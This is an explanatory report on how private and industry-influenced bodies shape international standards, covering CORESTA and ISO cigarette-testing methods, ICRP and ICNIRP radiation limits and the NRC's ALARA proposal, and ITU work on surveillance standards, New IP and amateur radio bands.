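The Cooperation Centre for Scientific Research Relative to Tobacco (CORESTA) began in 1955 as a research organisation for tobacco industry chemists. Its members are mainly cigarette companies and state tobacco monopolies. It published a smoking-machine method in 1969, a year after ISO set up its tobacco committee, TC 126.

The fullest account of how the two worked together is *Whose standard is it, anyway?*, which Stella Aguinaga Bialous and Derek Yach published in the journal Tobacco Control in June 2001. Bialous and Yach, who was then a senior WHO official, searched internal company files that became public through the settlement of American lawsuits against the tobacco industry. The companies had never expected outsiders to read these files, which include minutes, letters and strategy papers.

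At the committee's 1995 meeting in South Africa, only seven of the 52 people present identified themselves as representing a national standards body, and two more came from the German secretariat. The others did not necessarily work for tobacco companies, but a Philip Morris employee had estimated in 1993 that industry made up about 80% of the committee. He advised doing the technical work in CORESTA and then having ISO endorse it. The committee's chair had worked for Imperial Tobacco, had led CORESTA's technology group, and was credited with inventing a type of ventilated filter.

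CORESTA usually developed a method, tested it across laboratories and passed it to ISO to turn into a standard. In 1997 its members noted that ISO would publish their method for measuring nicotine in indoor air with only editorial changes. Outsiders sometimes intervened. In 1996 the British standards body proposed changes to the smoking methods, and government laboratories also wanted a say. CORESTA held back its revised text until ISO had decided, so that the two versions would stay nearly identical. For roll-your-own cigarettes, it planned to invite government laboratories only after its members had settled the method.

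A Philip Morris memo from 1993 is the best evidence that the industry changed a result. Europe was about to limit tar to 15 mg, and the company had assembled a team covering 23 countries to replace their differing tests with one. The new ISO method, which took three years of work, gave readings about 1 mg lower for a cigarette with around 16 mg of tar. The measured tar in European Marlboros fell from about 15.5 mg to 14.5 mg, and the executive who wrote the memo noted that the company had not changed the product. He had a motive to exaggerate his team's success. Governments would probably have wanted a common method anyway, but they had no obvious reason to choose one that moved a leading brand below the limit.

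The files also record a dispute between competitors. In the 1980s British American Tobacco sold Barclay cigarettes as having 1 mg of tar, but they gave 5 mg when a smoker's lips blocked the air channels in the filter. Philip Morris objected, and the two companies argued over the test at ISO meetings in France, Turkey and China. In 1989 they agreed that CORESTA would devise a new method for channelled filters without changing the readings for ordinary ventilated ones. Philip Morris dropped its litigation. Both companies knew that smokers also block the ventilation holes in ordinary filters, but competition between them led only to a correction for Barclay's design.

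Philip Morris also explained why it preferred an international body. It wrote in a 1990 document that arguing with local authorities often brought in the anti-smoking lobby, while a "precooked" solution from a credible international organisation was often accepted unchanged.

### The industry's reply

The industry's published answer was Baker's (2014) *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, which a tobacco research journal had accepted in December 2001. Baker accused Bialous and Yach of building their case on "a few highly selective quotations" from company memos. The US Federal Trade Commission, a government agency, had specified the first standard in 1966, and CORESTA's 1969 method was similar in many respects. National methods then diverged, producing differences of about 10% in tar readings. ISO removed those differences in 1991, after CORESTA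 had run many comparisons between laboratories.

Baker also argued that nobody had expected the test to predict what a smoker inhales. The Federal Trade Commission said so in 1967, and Bialous and Yach report the same. The test was meant to compare cigarettes under identical conditions. Public health scientists had called for lower-tar cigarettes since the 1950s, and some health authorities chose to base limits on the machine's figures. Baker added that people who switch to low-tar cigarettes make up only part of the difference, so they still take in less.

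He is right about the origin, which weakens the claim that the industry invented an undemanding test for its own benefit. Without CORESTA, governments would probably still have started with something like the American method. His reply is less convincing about what followed. Manufacturers designed filters that scored well on the test and sold the results as "light" and "mild". The industry also had the expertise to propose a second, harsher test long before anyone else at ISO did.

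The Marlboro figures above are consistent with the claim that smokers compensate only partly, because the weaker brand still gave less tar under intense smoking. But the difference was much smaller than the ISO figures implied, and machine yields cannot show how much less a real smoker inhales.

Health groups bear some responsibility too. Bialous and Yach acknowledge that these groups had largely neglected ISO's committees. CORESTA ran the laboratory comparisons that a new method needs, and hardly anyone outside the industry offered to do so.

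### A stricter test, inside ISO and outside it

In 2003 governments adopted the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Under Article 5.3, the parties must protect their tobacco-control policies from the tobacco industry's commercial and other interests, in accordance with national law. Other articles require the parties to regulate what tobacco products contain and emit, and they need tests to do this. Health agencies pressed for better tests inside ISO and also wrote their own.

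In 2007 the British standards body asked ISO to develop a more intense smoking method. Twenty of the tobacco committee's 26 members voted to set up Working Group 10 and to invite WHO's experts. They also decided that the group should not present a draft until it had considered WHO's forthcoming method. In 2010 the group commissioned a trial that compared the ISO and Canadian settings on ten products. Of the 35 participants that ISO (2014) lists, about 20 were cigarette manufacturers and about five were public testing laboratories, including that of the Dutch product safety authority. The secretariat coded the results so that nobody could tell which laboratory had produced them, which limited the scope for favouritism.

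According to ISO (2013), a separate team reviewed research on how people smoke and was asked to recommend new machine settings. The standard, ISO (2018), appeared in October 2018, eleven years after the British proposal. Its settings are the same as Canada's from 1999: a 55 ml puff every 30 seconds with all the filter's ventilation holes blocked. A committee full of tobacco companies eventually published the stricter test, but the old standard remained, and regulators could go on using it.

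Because of the delay, ISO still offered only the weaker test when the EU revised its tobacco directive in 2014, and legislators named it again. They might have cited a stricter ISO standard if one had existed. But the European Commission can update the directive's test methods, and it has not switched in the eight years since the new standard appeared. ISO's slowness therefore only partly explains why the directive still uses the weaker test.

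A government that switches to intense puffing must also change other parts of the test, because intense puffing drives more water into the filter pad, which makes tar harder to measure. ISO's companion standard for collecting the smoke does not cover tar when a laboratory uses the usual extraction procedure, according to the standards catalogue iTeh.

Outside ISO, WHO set up its Tobacco Laboratory Network, or TobLabNet, in 2005. Its members are government, university and other independent laboratories in all six WHO regions. WHO says it created the network because tobacco companies made up by far the largest share of ISO's technical committees. No industry representative may attend the network's meetings or help to validate its methods. WHO published the network's intense smoking procedure in 2012 and a method for nicotine and carbon monoxide in smoke in 2016. The treaty's parties asked WHO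 for tests of 12 priority substances, nine of them poisons in smoke.

The rival methods are more similar than their origins suggest. *Comparison of WHO SOPs, CORESTA CRMs and ISO Standards* (2017), a study by employees of Imperial Brands companies, found broadly similar chemistry but major differences in details such as sample preparation. It also criticised WHO's methods for covering too few kinds of product. According to WHO's own sheet, some of its methods refer to ISO ones because many regulators still use the ISO test and laboratories need results for both. The important disagreement is about how the machine should smoke the cigarette.

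### The Dutch lawsuit

In 2018 a Dutch campaign group, the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, and 14 other organisations asked the country's product safety authority, the NVWA, to enforce the EU limits on cigarettes as people actually smoke them. They wanted the authority to test with the stricter Canadian method and order manufacturers to withdraw brands that failed. The authority refused, and the foundation sued.

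The case reached the EU's highest court twice. The first judgment, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Filter cigarettes* (2022), upheld the directive's reference to ISO. The judges held that Article 5.3 does not forbid all industry participation, only influence by the industry's interests on tobacco policy. The companies' role in setting the ISO standards did not by itself make the law invalid. This reading is narrower than WHO's practice, which keeps the industry out entirely.

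The judges also found that the ISO standards bound manufacturers but not the general public, because the EU had never published them in its Official Journal. This helped the foundation's case, and the Rotterdam court then ruled in its favour, finding that the ISO method took too little account of smokers covering the holes in the filter.

The regulator and the tobacco companies appealed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* (2026) lists Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco companies on the same side as the NVWA and the health ministry. The government was defending its legal duty to apply the directive, but the ministry disliked the test. In a letter to parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Tabaksbeleid* (2023), it said that the tobacco industry had developed the prescribed method and that another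 was much more realistic.

In April 2026 the EU judges decided that the foundation could not demand another method, because it had been able to read the ISO standards. They added that the public must have free access to standards that EU health law relies on, at the EU's expense, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). This could affect standards well beyond tobacco, since standards bodies earn money by selling their texts. The Dutch appeals tribunal followed the ruling on 13 October 2026. Its decision is final, and the regulator need not use the stricter method, according to Nieuws.nl's *College wijst strengere meetmethode sjoemelsigaretten af* (2026).

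Campaigners now look to the Commission. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), published on the foundation's own website, calls for a new method in the coming revision of the directive. *Cigarette emissions* (2026), from France's National Committee Against Smoking, also identifies a possible route through the tobacco treaty, whose parties could agree on a common method. Governments would decide in both places, and the foundation would have to persuade them.

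### Heated tobacco and the committee in 2026

Heated tobacco products warm a stick of tobacco without burning it, so they need their own test. Laboratories at first borrowed methods from CORESTA and from the cigarette standards. For *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products*, chemists followed a CORESTA report to prepare the sticks and a CORESTA method to puff them, taking a three-second, 55 ml puff every 30 seconds. ISO published its own puffing standard for these products, ISO 5501-1, in 2024. *Assessing the comparability of toxic emissions reduction from heated tobacco aerosols* describes it as the successor to a modified version of ISO's intense cigarette method.

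The tobacco committee has working groups on heating systems and nicotine pouches, and a subcommittee on vaping. The German standards body still provides the secretariat. CORESTA and two European trade associations, which represent makers of rolling paper and smoking tobacco, have the highest grade of liaison status. ISO gives the same grade to WHO, the European Commission and the Framework Convention Alliance, a coalition of health groups, so the industry's critics can now nominate experts too. The committee's public page does not name the experts in each working group or their employers, so outsiders cannot tell from it who wrote the heated tobacco standard. CORESTA's earlier methods make it likely that the industry had a leading role, but they do not prove that it shaped any particular figure in the standard.

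The same lack of information makes it hard to judge whether other ISO committees work like this one. Bialous and Yach could trace the industry's strategy only because lawsuits had made its files public, and few other industries have had to disclose so much. Another committee may have a better reputation only because fewer of its documents are public.

Tobacco may be an extreme case. Many committees include companies that buy the product or bear the damage if it fails, and so have an interest in a demanding test. The committee on battery packaging for aircraft, although not an ISO one, had co-chairs from Boeing and a battery association. Cigarette makers faced no comparable customer. Health agencies also had a principled reason to stay away, and when they do, the industry's share of the seats grows.

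Some of these conditions exist in other ISO committees, where consumer groups are also scarce and cannot afford laboratory trials like CORESTA's. A one-sided committee can still write a sound test, but the danger is greatest when a government later bases a legal limit on that test, because the companies that wrote the test also design the products that must pass it.

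## Radiation dose limits from a private commission to the International Atomic Energy Agency

A private body, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), wrote the dose limits used in radiation safety. It is a charity registered in England and Wales, with a small secretariat in Ottawa. No government votes on its recommendations, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear safety, bases its standards on them, and most countries' laws follow them closely.

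The limits apply to ionising radiation, which can damage DNA and includes x-rays, gamma rays and the particles that radioactive material gives off. Regulators express the dose in sieverts, a unit that accounts for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. Natural sources such as radon gas and cosmic rays give the average person roughly 2 to 3 millisieverts (mSv, thousandths of a sievert) a year.

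### Members and money

An international congress of radiologists set up the commission in 1928. Its governing body, the Main Commission, approves every report and consists of a chair and up to twelve other members. Four committees cover the effects of radiation, the calculation of doses, medicine and practical application. Task groups write the drafts, and there were 31 of these groups at the end of 2025. According to ICRP (2026), 355 members and 75 mentees took part that year, all of them volunteers who serve as independent experts. Some work for national regulators. The chair, Werner Rühm, comes from Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection.

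Under ICRP's *Constitution of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2016), the members of the Main Commission are the charity's trustees, and only they can appoint new members. They must consider a candidate's skills, knowledge and experience, but they need no approval from a government or a scientific society. The encyclopedia entry *International Commission on Radiological Protection* puts the turnover at three to five members every four years.

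The commission had an income of about £690,000 in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*. Between 2016 and 2020, 79% of its regular income came from voluntary contributions and the rest from sales of its publications. Governments and their agencies give most of the money. In 2022 the German environment ministry gave CAD 161,327, about a fifth of all grants, and the IAEA itself gave CAD 64,522. Nuclear operators, suppliers and trade associations, including Bruce Power, Cameco and the World Nuclear Association, gave about 11%, or 19% if Japan NUS, a consulting firm that does nuclear work, is included.

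### From bomb survivors to a dose limit

The most important evidence comes from the survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers have tracked their deaths since 1950 and their new cancers since 1958, and have found that cancer rates rise with the dose a person received. ICRP also considered studies of patients, workers and people exposed to radiation in their environment, but found that most of the environmental studies lacked adequate data on doses and tumours.

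Below about 100 mSv, any extra cancers are hard to distinguish from those that would have occurred anyway. For these doses, ICRP uses the linear no-threshold model, assuming that risk rises in direct proportion to dose, however small. In its 2007 recommendations, ICRP supported this assumption with laboratory evidence that radiation causes complex DNA breaks that cells struggle to repair correctly. It called the model scientifically plausible and prudent, but thought unambiguous proof was unlikely ever to appear.

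The bomb survivors received their dose in an instant, whereas workers usually receive theirs slowly. Experiments on animals and cells suggest that slow exposure does less damage, so ICRP halved the risk estimate. The factor of two is a judgement, and in 2006 a committee of the US National Academies chose 1.5 instead, which would make the estimated risk a third higher.

After this adjustment, ICRP put the risk of cancer and inherited disease, weighted for severity, at 5.7% per sievert for the whole population and 4.2% for adult workers. It rounds the overall risk to 5% for practical purposes. If 10,000 workers each received 20 mSv in a year, the model would predict about eight extra cases (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.042). In a rich country, roughly 4,000 of those workers would develop cancer anyway, so the effect is hard to detect even in a large study.

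ICRP acknowledges that turning this risk into a limit also involves social judgements, which may differ from one society to another. In 1956 its recommendations corresponded to 50 mSv a year for workers and 5 mSv for the public. It cut the public limit to 1 mSv in 1985. In 1990, after new analysis of the bomb survivors had raised the estimated risk, it cut the workers' limit to an average of 20 mSv. By 2007 the estimated risk for workers had fallen from 5.6% to 4.2% per sievert, but ICRP considered the difference too small to matter and kept the limits.

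ICRP's 2007 recommendation for workers is a limit of 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The public limit is 1 mSv a year. Neither limit applies to patients undergoing treatment or to informed volunteers on a life-saving rescue. Even below these limits, ICRP wants operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", taking economic and social factors into account. This principle, known as ALARA, goes back to ICRP's 1954 advice to reduce exposure to the lowest possible level.

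### From recommendation to law

The IAEA's governing body has decided that the agency's Basic Safety Standards must take into account the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). The IAEA issued new editions in 1982 and 1996, following ICRP's recommendations of 1977 and 1990, and an interim edition in 2011, following those of 2007. A draft of the interim edition, *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources*, went to a commission on safety standards for endorsement. The edition's sponsors were the IAEA, the UN's food, labour and health agencies, the Pan American Health Organization and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The standards bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in projects that it assists. Otherwise, each government decides whether to write them into its law.

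South Africa did so in its rules on hazardous substances. Acts Online's *Regulations relating to Group IV Hazardous Substances* gives the same whole-body limits as ICRP, including the five-year average for workers. The European Union and the United States appear beside the international texts in ORSIF's *International Framework Comparison*. The main limits, in mSv a year, are:

| Text | Workers, whole body | Workers, lens of the eye | Public, whole body |
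|---|---|---|---|
| ICRP | 20 on average, 50 at most | 20 on average (150 until 2011) | 1 |
| IAEA standards | 20 on average, 50 at most | 20 on average | 1 |
| EU directive | 20, or 100 over five years | 20, or 100 over five years | 1 |
| South African regulation | 20 on average, 50 at most | 150 | 1 |
| US rules | 50 | 150 | 1 |

The limit for the eye is the clearest evidence of ICRP's influence. In 2007 ICRP kept it at 150 mSv while it waited for new data on cataracts. The cover of the IAEA's March 2011 draft listed the limit as awaiting a final decision. ICRP lowered its limit to 20 mSv later that year, and the IAEA did the same. Without ICRP's change, the agency would probably have kept 150 mSv, at least in that edition. But the South African and US entries show that national rules can keep the old limit for years.

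### Why governments defer to a charity

ICRP began work 20 years before WHO and almost 30 years before the IAEA, so when those agencies needed limits, they could adopt an existing set. ICRP's constitution also limits its role by leaving codes of practice and regulations to national bodies, so a ministry that adopts its figures still controls inspections, licences and penalties.

ICRP's scientific standing matters too. A small country would struggle to assemble its own specialists in cancer statistics, dosimetry and radiobiology, and ICRP offers such specialists' advice free. The UN's scientific committee on radiation reviews the same evidence and reached a similar view of low doses in 2000. Because several UN agencies co-sponsor the IAEA standards, a labour ministry and a health ministry receive the same limits from the agencies they deal with. The International Labour Organization also refers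 to ICRP's recommendations in its guidance on its radiation convention, according to ICRP's *Governance*.

Governments can also influence the recommendations before ICRP publishes them. The 2007 text took eight years to prepare and went through two rounds of public consultation. The OECD's nuclear agency held seven workshops on it and assessed four drafts in detail. ICRP grants "formal relations" to bodies such as WHO, whose representatives may advise the Main Commission and attend committee meetings. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which an intergovernmental body admits private organisations as observers.

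ICRP's influence is hard to separate from that of the regulators who work in it, fund it and comment on its drafts. Without ICRP, the UN's scientific committee or national academies would probably have produced similar estimates of risk, but another body might well have chosen different limits. The United States had access to the same science and kept its annual limit for workers at 50 mSv. ICRP's particular contribution was to turn a disputed estimate into one set of figures that most governments were willing to copy.

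### Objections to the commission

The way ICRP appoints its members leaves it open to the criticism that it is a closed circle. A scientist who rejects the linear model, or who thinks the limits are far too high, has to persuade people who have spent years defending the system. ICRP responds that it posts all its draft reports for outsiders to comment on and that its task groups include specialists from outside its committees. But consultation gives critics no say in who decides, and the Main Commission makes the final decision on every report.

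Critics also object to ICRP's closeness to regulators and the nuclear industry. In September 2025 it held a workshop with the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, on putting the system into practice. ICRP replies that its donors accept they cannot influence its programme or choice of members, and that its members are unpaid. Its constitution requires trustees to withdraw from discussions where their personal interests may conflict with their duty to the charity.

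These safeguards limit financial influence better than they limit the effects of a shared outlook. A regulator who helps write a recommendation at ICRP may later have to judge it as a government official, and is unlikely to find much wrong with it. The 2025 annual report lists committee members by country without naming their employers, which makes such overlaps harder to check. None of this proves that the industry has changed a limit. The largest reductions, in 1985 and 1990, went against its commercial interests.

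ICRP's limits face opposition from both sides. The campaigner Webb (2026), in *Radiation Protection*, argues that current standards underestimate the danger to workers and the public, and reports that unions and environmental groups want tighter ones. ICRP maintains that its 5% estimate still fits the evidence, and that a limit is only a ceiling because operators must keep reducing doses below it. The second argument holds only where regulators enforce that duty, known as ALARA (as low as reasonably achievable).

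Others think the system is too strict. The French academies of sciences and medicine argued in 2005 that radiation has a practical threshold below which it does not cause cancer. Some laboratory studies suggest that low doses prompt cells to defend themselves. ICRP considered this research but judged it too uncertain to use. It also pointed out that the human data behind its risk estimate would already reflect any protective effect in people. That argument is weaker for very small doses, where the human data are inconclusive.

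ICRP has made one concession to this side by advising against multiplying tiny doses by huge populations to predict cancer deaths, because the uncertainty at low doses is too great.

The World Nuclear Association complains of a "double standard", according to *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026), a report from its own news service, World Nuclear News. Governments do not control the doses people receive from food, their surroundings and flights, but regulate planned exposure from human activities however small the dose. Under the linear model, an extra millisievert adds the same risk whatever its source. The comparison with natural radiation therefore raises the question of whether reducing small industrial doses is worth the cost, but it does not show that those doses are harmless.

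### The United States reconsiders

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order directing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, to reconsider the linear model and ALARA and to consider fixed limits instead. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order stated that these models "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) links the order to the president's aim of quadrupling nuclear energy production.

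The NRC's proposal of July 2026 would keep the linear model and the existing dose limits for workers and the public, but replace ALARA with a "graded approach", under which precautions become stricter as doses near the limit (NRC, 2026). The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that it would also raise the dose limits for radioactive releases from nuclear sites. Existing operators could keep their current programmes. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called the proposal potentially the most significant revision of the NRC's radiation standards since 1991. The public had until 31 August to comment.

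The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to an extra rule on top of a road's speed limit, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). He thinks the principle creates ambiguity and that removing it leaves safety standards intact. The comparison is fair from the operators' side, since they cannot be sure in advance what an inspector will consider reasonable. But if risk falls with every reduction in dose, as the NRC still assumes, a cheap reduction below the limit is worth making. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* similarly objects that the NRC confirmed the science while weakening the rule that depends on it.

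The effect on exposure is uncertain. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, writes that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. Little may change at plants that keep their present programmes, so new reactors designed without ALARA could matter more. ALARA is more important in the US than in countries with a worker limit of 20 mSv, because the US limit is 50 mSv. The Energy Department, which runs the government's nuclear sites, has already stopped using ALARA.

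ICRP had no formal means of stopping any of this, since it cannot vote, sue or impose penalties. The United States had already declined to adopt its lower limit for workers. The NRC's decision to keep the linear model is not clear evidence of ICRP's influence, because American scientific bodies had reached the same view. ICRP would face a greater threat if other governments followed the United States, and Webb reports that unions and public health groups are urging them not to.

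### ICRP's own review

ICRP is also reviewing its system so that it can replace the 2007 recommendations. Its task groups are studying how to estimate risk at low doses, how to count the harm from cancer, whether to include heart and circulatory disease, and what "reasonable" and "tolerable" should mean. The last subject bears directly on the American complaint about ALARA. ICRP published a memorandum on the essentials of the system in September 2025. In October, the United Arab Emirates' nuclear regulator hosted ICRP's symposium in Abu Dhabi, which 684 delegates attended.

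Both sides can make their case, but organisations that can spare specialists for years of technical meetings have an advantage in the review. The nuclear industry can spare them more easily than most unions or residents' groups.

### The commission for radio waves

Another private commission, the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), sets exposure limits for radio waves, including those from phones and masts. It has a chair, a vice-chair and up to 12 other members. They serve as independent experts, and ICNIRP publishes their declarations of personal interests. Sitting members, public bodies and an international association of radiation protection societies nominate candidates. WHO recommends ICNIRP's limits to governments, and the International Telecommunication Union uses them in its guidance on measuring exposure near antennas.

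ICNIRP bases its limits on a threshold. At radio frequencies the main established harm is heating, and in its 2020 guidelines ICNIRP takes 4 watts of absorbed power per kilogram of body weight as the level that raises body temperature by about 1°C. It divides this by 10 for workers and by 50 for the public, giving whole-body limits of 0.4 and 0.08 watts per kilogram. Critics believe that weaker exposure may cause harm in other ways. ICNIRP answers that the evidence does not establish such effects, so it has no equivalent of ALARA. Governments can set stricter limits, as Italy and Switzerland do for some antennas.

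## Facial recognition, internet protocols and amateur radio at the International Telecommunication Union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which uses ICNIRP's limits in its antenna guidance, lets paying members draft technical standards alongside governments. It calls its voluntary standards Recommendations. It also administers the Radio Regulations, a treaty that divides the radio spectrum among broadcasters, aircraft, satellites and other users.

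Between 2017 and 2023, Chinese companies wrote surveillance standards at the ITU, the equipment maker Huawei proposed a redesign of the internet's basic protocol, and volunteer radio hobbyists defended the frequencies they use. The hobbyists kept most of their existing access, while Huawei, which sought the largest change, got almost none of what it asked for.

### Surveillance standards from Chinese companies

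The Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*, based on leaked ITU documents, brought this work to public notice in December 2019. It reported that companies including ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom were proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Human rights campaigners called the proposals a threat to civil liberties, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019).

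A paper proposed the facial recognition text in October 2017, and the ITU registered the project that November, according to ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). Editors were still updating the draft in October 2019. The next steps depended on the ITU's two approval routes.

Drafts with policy or regulatory implications cannot take the fast route, under a rule that APT (2020), a regional group of Asia-Pacific governments, reprinted with amendments. For other drafts, the responsible study group first agrees that the text is ready, and the ITU then publishes it for a four-week last call. If nobody sends a substantive comment, the draft becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. Otherwise, the editors try to resolve the comments, and the ITU either holds a shorter second review or returns the draft to the study group.

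On the fast route, silence counts as agreement, and few members have the staff to read dozens of drafts in a few weeks. At its April 2021 meeting, the study group on multimedia sent 24 texts to the fast route and one to the slow route, according to ITU (2021). The ITU approved 32 of the 34 texts in one fast-route batch. The slow route is harder to pass because the ITU consults governments first, and a single government can block approval at the final meeting.

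The study group moved the facial recognition draft to the slow route in March 2020, three months after the newspaper report. In April 2021 a further paper proposed dropping the draft, and the group agreed that month to stop work, so the ITU never adopted the text that attracted the most criticism. The timing suggests that publicity made governments treat the draft as a political matter, but the ITU's record contains no explanation for the change, and the companies may have lost interest in a text that any government could now block. If the publicity was the cause, journalists and campaigners outside the ITU had more effect on this draft than any member that opposed it from inside.

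The ITU approved other surveillance texts. In May 2019 it published requirements for video surveillance that uses big-data analysis to search footage and to detect and predict events, according to StandICT.eu's *ITU-T F.743.7*. The April 2021 meeting that ended the facial recognition work also sent three surveillance texts for fast-track approval, covering software-controlled cameras, the processing of footage close to the camera, and tests for surveillance networks. In December 2022 the ITU approved requirements for ultra-high-definition surveillance cameras on 5G networks. ITU's *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera* (2022) lists five supporting members: Huawei, Dahua, China Telecom, China Mobile and a Chinese electronics standards institute.

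A text on recognising vehicles shares two editors with the abandoned facial recognition text. The ITU registered the vehicle text in August 2018 and kept it on the fast route. The study group agreed in October 2025 that it was ready, and it went to last call, according to ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2025). A number plate can identify a driver almost as well as a face can, so the two texts were probably treated differently more because of the headlines about faces than because of any difference in their effect on privacy.

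### Who was absent, and why a voluntary text matters

Western companies could take part in this work, but they mostly write their standards in other organisations, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the mobile-phone partnership 3GPP, which the Financial Times describes as dominated by European and North American industry. China, by contrast, sends the largest delegation to the ITU's study groups, and Huawei is said to have introduced some 2,000 proposals there, according to *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*.

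Privacy specialists seem to have been missing too. The surveillance group's tasks include considering "security and privacy aspects", but the five outside bodies it plans to work with are all standards organisations or industry forums, according to ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services*. It justifies the work by the size of the market, with forecast growth from about $37 billion in 2018 to $68 billion in 2023. To object from inside, a civil liberties group would have had to pay the membership fee and get its government's clearance.

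The Financial Times, citing experts, reported that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. Many of them also buy Chinese infrastructure under the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's overseas construction programme. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, told the newspaper that African states tended to accept proposed standards because they lacked the resources to write their own. A ministry buying cameras can copy an ITU standard into its tender, and the company that drafted the standard already makes a product that complies. The evidence that this happens often is mainly expert opinion. A government that accepts Chinese finance for a surveillance network might well buy the same cameras even without an ITU standard.

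### Huawei's New IP proposal

The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules that lets separate networks exchange data. A device splits its data into packets and labels each with a numerical address, which is 32 bits long in IPv4 and 128 bits in the newer IPv6. Each router along the way reads the address and passes the packet on, with no guarantee of when it will arrive. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers, maintains the protocol.

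In September 2019, Huawei, the operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and a Chinese research academy asked the ITU's standardisation advisory group to start a project across the whole standardisation sector. NANOG's *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns; According to ISOC* reports that Huawei made another submission in January 2020, to an ITU group studying the networks of 2030. In *Internet Evolution Approaches* (2022), Badran, of the non-profit Internet Society, describes New IP as a set of proposals for "extending and redesigning the traditional IP".

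New IP would have changed both addresses and routing. Addresses could have varied in length, with short ones for devices such as simple sensors, and could have identified a service or a piece of content as well as a place on the network. Routers could have reserved a path for some traffic, much as a telephone exchange holds a circuit open for a call. This would have suited uses such as the remote control of machines, where a late packet is useless. Huawei and its partners never published a complete specification, so critics had only an outline to judge.

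A router can forward a packet only if it can read the address, so networks that adopted New IP would have needed gateways to reach those that did not. Whoever ran the gateways would have gained some control over the traffic. Human rights campaigners feared that this would make it easier for governments to track people or cut them off.

The RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, used its own ITU membership to object. Its *Response to “New IP, Shaping Future Network” proposal* (2020), submitted for the advisory group's February 2020 meeting, called the technical rationale flawed and the alternative designs "unrealistic and unproven". It argued that market adoption would take decades and that the proposal would duplicate the IETF's work. It also objected to replacing internet engineers' bottom-up decision-making. As an address registry,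 the RIPE NCC has an interest in keeping the present address system, but other engineers could check its prediction about adoption.

The IETF made a similar case in a formal reply, which China's academic network, CERNET (2020), published in Chinese with the English original. The IETF asked the ITU to send anyone proposing changes to IETF technology to the IETF first, and to refuse such proposals until the IETF had discussed them. It promised to do the same for proposals about ITU technology. It saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet the needs Huawei described, and warned that a replacement designed from the top down would create isolated networks.

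ETNO, which represents European telecommunications operators, also rejected the proposal, even after its sponsors had renamed it "future vertical communication networks" and taken it to two ITU study groups. Its opposition matters because operators were potential customers, who would have had to buy the new equipment and run it beside the old. Britain, Sweden and the United States were among the governments that opposed New IP. Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia supported it, according to France-IX's *RIPE opposes the "New IP" plan*.

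The ITU never started the project. Members were negotiating the study groups' work for the next few years, and the revised plan that the ITU prepared for its 2022 assembly left out the questions on which they could not agree, according to RIPE NCC's *Status update ITU discussions*. The update does not name New IP, but the proposal depended on such questions. The opponents' efforts overlapped so much that the proposal would probably have failed even if one of them had not taken part. Western governments alone could have prevented consensus. The engineers showed that the objection had a technical basis and was not just rivalry with China. This would have mattered most to governments with no strong view.

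Even if the ITU had adopted New IP, Huawei would still have had to persuade the world's network operators to install it. The surveillance companies needed much less cooperation, because a ministry can buy a camera system without asking other countries to change theirs.

### Radio amateurs and the 2019 conference

Radio amateurs are licensed hobbyists who build and operate their own stations and sometimes relay messages after disasters. The International Amateur Radio Union (IARU), a federation of their national societies, is a sector member of the ITU. Amateurs share many of their frequencies with other services. A service with a secondary allocation must not interfere with the primary users of a band and cannot demand protection from interference they cause.

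Governments revise these allocations at a world radio conference every three or four years. Only government delegations can speak and decide in the formal sessions, while sector members can join the informal ones. Amateurs therefore attend as members of national delegations as well as representatives of the IARU. In 2019 the IARU's vice-president was a member of the Norwegian delegation. In 2023 Britain's amateur society was part of the delegation of Ofcom, the country's regulator (This Week in Amateur Radio, *Introducing the RSGB WRC-23 Blog*, 2023).

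In 2019 France proposed studying whether aircraft could use 144–146 MHz, one of the most popular amateur bands, for communications unrelated to flight safety. In response, IARU's *Regarding proposed non-safety aeronautical mobile studies in the 144-146 MHz* (2019) calculated the interference from an aircraft transmitting at just 1 watt. Because an aircraft has a clear line of sight to the horizon, its signal weakens only with distance. At 100 km the signal would still exceed the accepted interference level for a sensitive amateur receiver by 63 decibels, a factor of about two million. From 10,000 metres above Berlin, it would reach receivers up to almost 500 km away, including those in Copenhagen and Prague. Depending on the aircraft's altitude, between 1,600 and 41,000 amateurs with suitable equipment would be within range.

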